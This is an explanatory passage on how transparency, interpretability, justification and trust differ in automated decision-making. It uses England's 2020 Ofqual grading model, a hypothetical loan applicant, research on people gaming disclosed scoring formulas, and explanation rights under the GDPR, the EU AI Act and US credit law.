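A-levels are exams that many English students take at about 18, and university places often depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, held a consultation and then confirmed in *Exceptional arrangements for awarding qualifications this summer* that students would receive calculated grades. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the model then worked in three steps:

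1. It took the school's past results in the subject.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It handed out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If the model predicted two As for a class of 20, the student ranked third would get a B at best, even if her teacher had given her an A. When a school had only a few students in a subject, past results were a poor guide, so the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

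Ofqual was open about nearly all of this. It published a 319-page report and a short summary, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), which set out its aims, method and test results. It had even considered how easily it could explain each candidate model to schools. Its main aim was fairness between students at different schools, since some teachers had graded more generously than others. It also wanted grades to keep their value, and the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

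According to Pamuk, almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Ofqual's summary included a more reassuring figure, that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. Both figures can be true because a fall from A to B counts as "within one grade", even for a student who needed the A for a university place.

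The evidence of accuracy had similar gaps. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. The full report also found that the model gave exactly the right grade about as often as ordinary marking does, but this assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct. The 51-subject figure left out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject. Yet the model's special treatment of small classes was central to the complaint that it favoured private schools, where such classes are more common.

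Protests followed, and the government gave way within days. On 20 August, Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) explained that students would get the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the education department's most senior civil servant also left.

Pamuk thinks the model broke no law, and that the government's account of its aims helped people trace the results to particular choices and hold someone responsible. On this view, the justification served its purpose even though the public rejected it.

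Disclosure couldn't make the grades legitimate because the dispute was largely about what standard they should meet. Ofqual wanted grades that were comparable between schools and from year to year. Many students wanted grades that reflected their own work, but the model based them partly on how earlier students at the same school had done. Someone could understand every step of the model and still hold either view. The reversal didn't prove the critics right about everything, because once the teachers' grades stood, students with strict teachers lost out to students with generous ones, which was the unfairness Ofqual had tried to prevent.

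### Justification by tested reliability

Some philosophers think that good evidence of reliability can justify using a system whose workings nobody understands. Alex John London argued this about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies moods in bipolar disorder. They were right to prescribe these drugs because experience and trials showed that the drugs helped. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out not to work. London concluded that careful testing is a better reason to rely on a diagnostic system than a plausible account of how it works.

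In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if there are good signs that the system is reliable. These signs include technical checks, tests of whether the system still works when conditions change, expert judgement, and a record of past successes and failures.

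Requiring AI systems to be understandable can also lead to deaths. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, say that in medicine and elsewhere, choosing an interpretable model may mean choosing a less accurate one, and that it is better to face this trade-off openly. Suppose an opaque system misses five tumours in every thousand scans and an interpretable one misses eight. A hospital that chose the interpretable system would miss three more tumours per thousand scans, and would need to explain its choice to those patients.

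The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, however, because regulators usually want evidence that patients who take a drug do better than those who don't. Developers often test diagnostic systems only on old records, and the pneumonia model would have passed such a test. A system that had improved patients' health in a proper trial would be much easier to justify.

A test can also show how reliably a system achieves an aim, but not whether the aim is right. Doctors and patients mostly want the same outcome from a painkiller, so the question seldom arises there. It arises more often when a system recommends treatments, since one patient may want to live as long as possible and another may care more about avoiding pain. In lending, the question is unavoidable. If the lender's formula predicted repayment perfectly, the lender would be justified in trusting the predictions, but Ana could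 still object to being refused because she had moved. Ofqual's model raised the same problem, since its critics disagreed with the regulator about what made a grade fair.

Durán and Jongsma accept much of this. They say that a reliable result justifies believing, for example, that a patient probably has cancer, but isn't enough to justify acting on that belief. Doctors still have to consider what would be desirable for the patient.

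### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human beings. Human decision-makers are opaque too. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but nobody can confirm that those reasons led to it, and nobody asks what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations of algorithms should likewise offer the kind of practical reasons we accept from each other, and that demands for more usually apply a double standard.

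Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right, and described two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They applied their argument to automated transport. Self-driving cars show why a higher standard might be right. If a human driver says "I didn't see the lorry", we know roughly what went wrong and how to prevent it. But a car's software may miss a lorry in broad daylight for a reason that would never affect a person, and engineers can't repair the fault, or tell how many other cars share it, without looking at how the system works.

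Scale is another reason to ask more of a model. A loan officer biased against people who move affects only the applicants that officer sees, while a formula with the same bias affects everyone who applies. Pamuk adds that automation takes away people's chance to plead their case in person. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and notes that explanations can be easier to produce for an algorithm. An auditor can also run a model on a thousand altered applications in an afternoon, but a loan officer can't decide the same case a thousand times with a fresh mind.

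These arguments are mostly about explanation and testing, and they don't show that a human decision needs less justification. If it is wrong to refuse Ana a loan because she moved recently, it is equally wrong for a loan officer to do so on instinct, though it may be harder to prove.

England's students ended up with grades based on their teachers' judgements, which had gone through far less testing than the model. Ofqual reported that almost all the teachers it interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a "good day". Few people demanded that teachers publish their methods or error rates. This may have been a double standard, or students may have had good reason to prefer the judgement of someone who had seen their work. It is hard to tell which, because the teachers' grades were also higher overall.

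## Can a system meet one aim and fail the others?

England's exams regulator published its grading model in detail but failed to persuade students that their grades were fair. Similarly, a system can meet any one of the four aims and fail any other. That makes twelve combinations, and the example of Ana's lender, with a few changes, can illustrate all of them.

In this table, transparency means disclosure to applicants, and the trust may be undeserved.

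| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Interpretability | The lender publishes a neural network with a million parameters |
| Transparency | Justification | It publishes its formula but can't defend the points for staying at one address |
| Transparency | Trust | It publishes accurate error rates and deserves trust, but applicants remember a scandal under its previous owners |
| Interpretability | Transparency | Its formula is simple but secret |
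| Interpretability | Justification | Anyone can follow its rule, which takes 60 points off people born abroad |
| Interpretability | Trust | Ana can follow the formula but rightly doubts the clerks, who record 5% of payments wrongly |
| Justification | Transparency | It has good evidence and fair reasons for every input but tells applicants nothing |
| Justification | Interpretability | It uses an opaque model that independent tests have found accurate and fair |
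| Justification | Trust | Its refusals are well founded, but a false rumour puts applicants off |
| Trust | Transparency | It has treated local families well for decades and never told them how it scores them |
| Trust | Interpretability | Loan officers trust an opaque model because it has passed years of tests |
| Trust | Justification | Applicants trust a familiar brand, unaware that the lender falsifies payment records |

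One example is enough to prove that meeting one aim doesn't guarantee meeting another. It doesn't show how often systems meet one and fail another, and lenders that publish their formulas may well tend to have better formulas.

### Pairs that policy confuses

Legislators who pass a law requiring "transparent models" may have the ordinary sense of the word in mind and expect Ana to receive some information. But the lender could follow Lipton's technical sense and use an interpretable formula that it never shows her.

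Disclosure can also be mistaken for justification. If critics object to the points a lender gives for staying at one address, the lender may reply that applicants knew the rules. This answers a complaint about surprise, but the lender still has to show that the input predicts repayment and is fair to use. Its published reasons may also differ from the ones it acts on. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton notes that hiring and admissions decisions credited to virtues such as "leadership" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

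Good tests can justify using an opaque model where people agree on the aim. Lipton warned that using transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term might hold back the longer-term goal of better health care.

Trust and trustworthiness are the easiest pair to confuse, because a survey can measure trust with little effort. In such a survey, a familiar brand that falsified its records would score higher than an honest lender with a past scandal.

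### Gaming a published rule

The aims can also conflict. Lipton's example is the American credit score, which is meant to predict how likely someone is to repay. One input is the ratio of a person's debt to their credit limit. People can improve this ratio by asking for a higher limit and spending no more than before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores, and offer guides to improving them. Lipton concluded that such gaming may make the score worse at predicting repayment.

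Ana's lender could have the same problem if it published its formula and took applicants' word for how long they had lived at an address. Suppose it has records of 1,000 settled borrowers and 1,000 recent movers. Once the formula is public, some movers give their parents' address, where they are still registered. These applicants repay as often as other movers.

| Movers who give an old address | Repayment among people recorded as settled | Repayment among people recorded as movers |
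|---|---|---|
| None | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Half | 1,375 of 1,500 (91.7%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| All | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | No one left |

The difference between the groups was the lender's evidence for counting years at an address. It shrinks from 10 points to 6.7 when half the movers game the rule, and disappears when they all do. If Ana gives her true address, the lender will refuse her on weaker evidence than before, while approving other movers who are no more likely to repay.

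Real borrowers have gone further by paying to join strangers' credit card accounts. Americans can add other people to an account as "authorized users", who aren't liable for the debt but get the account's whole history on their own credit records. From 2007, companies charged people with poor records a fee to be added without receiving a card. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) simulated the effect by adding a 16-year-old account with a perfect payment history to each of 232,467 credit records. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores rose by 6.9 points on average, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of borrowers in the riskiest category moved out of it. These figures are close to the most that anyone could gain, because the added account was exceptionally good. FICO's developer responded by giving such accounts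 less weight. Keeping the exact formula secret would not have prevented the trick, because borrowers only needed to know that a long, clean history helps.

### What disclosure costs in accuracy

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how disclosing an algorithm's formula affected its performance in a field experiment in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if an algorithm guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some were told only which guess would earn them money. Others also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what different numbers of calls or texts would earn them, according to the study's online appendix (2026). Standard formulas performed 23% worse when they were disclosed.

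The researchers assumed that each further change in behaviour costs a person more than the last, so people stop when the next change would cost as much as it earns:

change in behaviour = weight in the formula ÷ cost of manipulation

An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives figures for 1,557 participants. The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent and added 0.625 cents for every call. The estimated cost of changing behavior was 0.035 for texts and 0.591 for calls, so a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. If everyone changed by the same amount, the designers could correct for it. But people near the top of the range found gaming 2.5 times easier than people near the bottom, which obscures the differences the formula relies on.

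Björkegren and colleagues therefore designed formulas to withstand gaming, mainly by giving less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. The deduction for each text fell to 0.107 cents. Disclosure reduced the performance of these formulas by only 9.3%, so much of the loss that seemed to come from transparency came from designing formulas as if nobody would react to them. But the participants were competing for small cash rewards, and someone who needs a large loan may try harder. When Colombia disclosed its formula for social benefits to local officials, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

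Some changes in behaviour are welcome. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe an insurer that predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted and the actual chance of a claim, while choosing another colour lowers only the prediction. A formula that uses only the causes of claims gives customers no reason to repaint their cars. Similarly, rewarding income is less risky for Ana's lender, since people who earn more can repay more easily. But *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) assumes that cheating is generally easier than honest effort, so the lender would still need to check payslips.

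A company may even benefit from publishing its formula. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that firms can benefit under a broad set of conditions, and that disclosure sometimes makes their predictions more accurate. This could happen if reliable borrowers found it easier than unreliable ones to do what the formula rewards, because doing it would then be a sign of reliability. Disclosure did not always make the users in the model better off.

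A lender could also disclose only part of its rule. In a test on artificial data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found that a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time. A fully disclosed rule that anticipated gaming was right 88.4% of the time, and accuracy rose to 99.2% when people knew three possible rules but not which one applied. Partial disclosure would serve the lender better than Ana, because she could no longer work out that she needed another 2,500 euros of income.

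The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold some information, but lenders can easily use it to withhold too much. It applies only to inputs that people can change or misreport with little effort. Ana can't undo a late payment, and the lender can ask for proof of her address. The lender can also show the whole formula to an auditor, who isn't applying for a loan and so has no reason to game it.

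### Trade secrets, privacy and unchecked trust

If rivals could copy a model that took years to build, lenders would have less reason to pay for better ones. This is a reason to protect the model itself, but not to withhold its error rates or the reasons for using an input. A lender can also prove some facts about a model without revealing it.

Justification can conflict with other people's privacy. The lender's case for counting years at an address depends on how past borrowers repaid, and Ana can't check it without information about them. Even totals can identify someone. If a table shows that one person moved to a village last year and that this person defaulted, the neighbours will know who it was. Individual explanations carry the same risk. If the lender explained Ana's refusal by describing the most similar applicant it had approved, she might recognise that applicant as a colleague.

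Trust can reduce the checking that keeps a lender trustworthy. Suppose 5,000 of a lender's files each contain a wrongly recorded payment. Applicants will find about 500 of these errors if one in ten checks their file, but only about 100 if an advertising campaign makes them so confident that one in fifty checks. Complaints would fall by 80% although the records were no better, and the lender would have less reason to improve them. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that loan officers who trust a model too much create a similar problem.

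### Accountability as the common aim

Some writers would object to separating the aims. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, argue that accountability is the key concept, because a demand for transparency or interpretability has little practical effect unless someone can enforce it. They define each term separately but arrange most of them as steps that lead to accountability. An organisation makes information available, ensures that people can understand it, and then selects some of it to explain a decision to a particular audience. Because the organisation may leave out embarrassing information, "reviewability" gives others the means to get the information they need.

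On this view, we can't say what Ana's lender should disclose until we know who must answer to whom, for what, by what standard, by what means and for what purpose. A court deciding whether to compensate Ana needs her file and the formula in a form that a judge can follow. Managers who want to prevent another error need to know how the clerk entered the payment. This approach is more useful than a general demand for openness. It also gives justification a clear role, because under Reuben Binns's definition of accountability, which Williams and colleagues quote, an organisation owes a justification.

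People can accept a bad justification. If the law allowed lenders to penalise applicants born abroad, a court could demand the lender's reasons, find them lawful and leave the formula in place. Calling someone to account does not by itself provide a standard for judging their reasons. Binns proposes that the reasons should be ones that all reasonable members of society share.

Trust fits the scheme less well. For the purpose of generating public trust, Williams and colleagues list giving out information as the practice and public opinion as the measure of success. The familiar brand with the falsified records could succeed by that measure.

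"Accountability" is as ambiguous as the other terms. Williams and colleagues describe what Jonathan Koppell calls "Multiple Accountabilities Disorder", in which an organisation tries to be accountable in every sense and pleases no one. Koppell counts transparency as one of five kinds of accountability, while Williams and colleagues treat it as a separate concept.

Others use transparency as the umbrella term. ITechLaw, an association of technology lawyers, defines it as telling people that an organisation uses AI, for what purpose, with what types of data and by what logic. A definition this broad does little harm if someone checks each item separately. It becomes misleading if a lender meets three of the four items and calls itself transparent, or if readers assume that a lender has justified its purpose because it has stated it.

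### When one aim supports another

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the lender's files at random, compares them with the borrowers' bank statements and finds no errors. If 1% of all the lender's files contained an error, a sample of 300 would have none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor therefore has good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and disclosure has produced evidence that the lender is trustworthy, at least in keeping records. This works only if the auditor chooses the files, the statements come directly from the banks or borrowers, and the lender can't reward the auditor for a good result. The evidence also loses its value if the lender later changes its software or staff.

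The audit gives Ana a reason to trust the lender's records only if the result is also accessible, intelligible and assessable to her, as O'Neill requires. Trust can in turn support disclosure, since borrowers are more likely to hand over bank statements if they trust the auditor to keep them private.

If someone who knows the subject examines an interpretable model, as a doctor could have done with the pneumonia model, it is easier to justify a decision or discover that it can't be justified. A good justification can then increase trust among people who hear it and accept the standard it uses.

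## What can a person affected by an automated decision demand by law?

Ana can demand an explanation or a reason from her lender only if a law gives her a right to it. A law that merely told lenders to "be transparent" would not help her much, because it would be hard to prove that a lender had broken it. To be enforceable, a duty has to settle five things:

1. who owes it, such as the lender or the company that built its model
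2. to whom they owe it, such as Ana, all applicants or a regulator
3. what they must supply, such as a score, a reason or a second look by a human being
4. the standard for judging what they supply, such as accuracy or clarity
5. the remedy if they fail, such as compensation, a fine or a new decision

The OECD's transparency principle covers the first three, but it doesn't define the "meaningful information" it recommends providing. It isn't binding, so it offers no remedy.

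Four laws go further and could apply to a refusal like Ana's, depending on where she lives. The EU has the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The United States has the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the UK has its own version of the GDPR, which it changed in 2025.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law | UK law since the reform |
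|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Whoever makes a significant decision by computer alone | The deployer of a high-risk system | The lender | Whoever makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| To whom | The person affected | A person who considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The refused applicant | The person affected |
| What they must supply | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
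| Standard | Concise, intelligible and true to the procedure used | "Clear and meaningful" | Specific and accurate | Largely left to regulators, ministers and courts |
| Remedy | Complaint, court order, compensation or fine | Complaint to a regulator, and penalties that each country sets | Damages and legal costs | Complaint, court order, compensation or fine |

All four serve transparency. The GDPR and the American rules also put some pressure on lenders to use interpretable models, because a lender has to know its reasons before it can state them. None of the four requires the lender to justify counting years at an address, and no court could order Ana to trust the lender.

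### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

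Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, doesn't mention explanations. The preamble does, but a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no rights by itself. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions without being asked, and Article 15 lets people request it.

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued instead that its binding articles entitled people only to a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before it had decided anyone's case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people to use their rights, including the right to contest a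 decision. Ana's lender could send every applicant the same leaflet under the narrower reading, but under the broader one it would have to tell her enough to challenge her refusal.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took the broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found that she couldn't be expected to pay.

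CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency sued, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

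That ruling was final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again. This time the judges had to work out exactly what to make the agency hand over, so they appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
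- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the bands within which different data received the same value

Ana's lender would have to disclose her three facts, its formula, and the 120, −40 and 10 points she received for them. If the lender awarded the same points for any stay of two to four years, it would have to disclose that band as well.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check what she was told. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Austrian judges saw clear signs that the information was false, and asked the Court of Justice whether she had a right under the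 GDPR to verify it.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result in their own case. The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the GDPR's official translations. The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian one "relevant", and the English and German ones can mean both easy to understand and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both understandable and useful.

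The Court reasoned that an explanation has to help people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument eight years earlier.

An organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the organisation used. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, so the second item on the expert's list could not have satisfied the duty by itself. But organisations can't use a model's complexity as an excuse not to explain.

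Ana's lender could probably still send her its formula if it explained in plain words what each part does, since a sum with four parameters isn't complex. A lender that used a neural network couldn't comply by sending her a million parameters. In O'Neill's terms, the Court requires the information to be accessible and intelligible.

The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court said that if the score the agency sent CK differed from the profile that led to the refusal, the agency had to explain how it had reached that profile. A lender that falsely told Ana it had refused her because of her age would be in breach, however clearly it wrote the letter.

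The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Ana's lender might therefore comply by telling her that she would have been approved with an income of 32,500 euros. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, because a counterfactual can be true and reveal almost nothing about the procedure. The two may be consistent if the Court meant all the data that the organisation took into account. The lender would then have to say how changes in Ana's income, late payments and years at her address would each have affected the result. But the judgment doesn't say this explicitly, and a national court could accept less.

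### Who examines a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this blanket exclusion, because a data protection authority or court has to weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The list of other customers' scores that the expert wanted could therefore go to the judges even if CK never saw it.

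This makes secrecy a much weaker defence, because Ana's lender could no longer end the matter by calling its formula confidential. But O'Neill's third condition, that Ana can check the explanation for herself, might still not be met. She would have to rely on an official to compare the explanation with the model, and the Austrian judges had needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

The case also shows that enforcing these rights can take longer than most people would stay in court over a contract worth 120 euros a year. CK had held a final judgment in her favour for more than five years by the time the Court of Justice ruled. The Court answered questions about what the GDPR means, and the case then went back to Vienna.

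### When a person takes part in the decision

The right in Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by computer. This once seemed to leave a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it, because a credit agency could say it only supplied a number and the lender could say its staff made the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court of Justice closed much of this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. If Ana's lender bought its scores from an agency and nearly always followed them, the agency would owe her an explanation.

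A lender could still avoid the rule by having a loan officer make a real decision in each case. Merely having someone click "approve" or "refuse" isn't enough. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in the Netherlands involving four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

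In a related case, six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers who had sued them specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. People can therefore obtain such information under the GDPR, at least if they are prepared to sue.

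### Contesting a decision without a standard

The right to contest a decision is less well defined than the right to an explanation. Article 22 doesn't specify when a challenge should succeed. If Ana can prove that she paid on time, she can use a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. If she objects to the points given for staying at one address, a loan officer could hear her objection and still refuse her.

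Discrimination law comes closer to requiring a justification. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation shows that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. If many of the recent movers in Ana's town belonged to an ethnic minority, the lender would need evidence that the number of years at an address predicts repayment, and might have to explain why it couldn't use rent payments instead.

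However, the person who complains must first present facts that suggest discrimination. To do that, Ana would probably need help from a regulator or a campaign group with access to many applicants' results. The directive also doesn't help people who are treated badly because they moved, unless movers belong disproportionately to a protected group.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the right of access and Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It presented the package as a simplification that could save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029.

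The first change would give companies more grounds to resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Ana's lender could argue that she only wanted evidence for a lawsuit about her loan. Two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, applied the proposed wording to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports that they concluded workers might have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get the same information. Their conclusion is a prediction about how courts would read a new text, but the problem is real, since people often want an explanation because they are in a dispute.

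The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), raised a similar objection. They supported protecting companies from abusive requests, but said that having another purpose should not be part of the definition of abuse. In a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, dropped that test and required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example when someone offers to withdraw a request in return for payment. Under this wording, Ana could ask for an explanation in order to sue, but the draft also mentioned requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a lender might try to use that phrase against her.

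The second change concerns Article 22, which the Commission wanted to reword as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the regulators also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle. The Council's draft restored the right not to be subject to such decisions.

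Both versions would still weaken the test of whether automation is "necessary" for a contract. At present, Ana can argue that it isn't, because a loan officer could decide equally well. Under the proposed wording, a loan officer's ability to make the decision would no longer prevent the lender from automating it. The Council's draft added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. It also kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the change would mainly affect whether a lender may automate a decision, rather than what it owes the applicant afterwards.

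None of this is law yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own. Parliament had not done so by mid-November. Until the two agree on a text, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment applies in full.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

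The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't. Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that it based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. If a loan officer considered Ana's score and then refused her, she might have no right to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86.

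She would get less, though. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Ana's lender might write, "Our model gave you 390 points, our cut-off is 400, and the loan officer found no reason to make an exception." This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements, but Ana still wouldn't know that a late payment had lowered her score by 40 points. Courts may require more, since the explanation must be "clear and meaningful", and the Court of Justice has already interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR as setting a high standard.

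Article 86 has other limits:

- It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It doesn't cover systems that detect financial fraud, because the Act excludes them from the high-risk category for credit.
- It gives way wherever other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source for fully automated decisions.
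- The Act sets no EU-wide fine for breaking it and leaves the penalties to each member state.

Ana's case may also fall outside the Act. Under the Act's preamble, a system that only follows rules written by people is not an "AI system". If staff chose the lender's four parameters by hand, the formula is probably not AI in the legal sense, and she would have no right under Article 86. She might have one if a computer fitted the same four numbers to past loans. The GDPR doesn't distinguish between these cases, which seems more sensible from Ana's point of view because her score is the same in both.

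The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for systems like credit scoring. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June. Article 86 belongs to a separate chapter on remedies, so Ana may already have the right it grants. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that none of its systems count as high-risk until the rules for classifying them apply.

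Even if the lender lost that argument, Ana would need to know that it had used AI. Article 26(11) of the Act gives her a right to be told, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists that right among those given new dates by the 2026 deal. The delay means Article 86 is of little practical use for now.

### Specific reasons in the United States

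American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a loan officer, a short formula or a neural network made the decision, so they avoid the European disputes about what counts as "solely" automated or as AI.

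Under the regulation, a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter about 390 points and a cut-off of 400, which might satisfy Article 86, would therefore break American law. The lender must give its principal reasons, and these must relate to factors it actually scored.

But under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In one of the commentary's examples, which fits Ana's case, the notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". She would learn which facts mattered but not how many more years of residence she needed, which a European counterfactual would show.

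The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose applicants just above the cut-off have an average income of 31,000 euros, 0.8 late payments and 2.6 years at their address, which gives a score of 405.

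| Factor | Ana's points | Shortfall from the average applicant | Shortfall from applicants just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 24 | 4 |
| Late payments | −40 | 0 | 8 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Under the first method, Ana's income is the main reason and her late payment isn't a reason at all, whereas under the second, her late payment is the main reason. The same freedom to choose a comparison makes attributions ambiguous, and here the regulator expressly permits it. Listing every factor would avoid the problem only if the formula is short, because the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

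In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in guidance on complex algorithms that lenders may not use a model if they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its results. Lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to confirm that these are accurate, which the agency warned may be impossible for some models. The duty to give reasons therefore limits, in effect, which models a lender can use. In further guidance in 2023, the agency warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real one wasn't listed.

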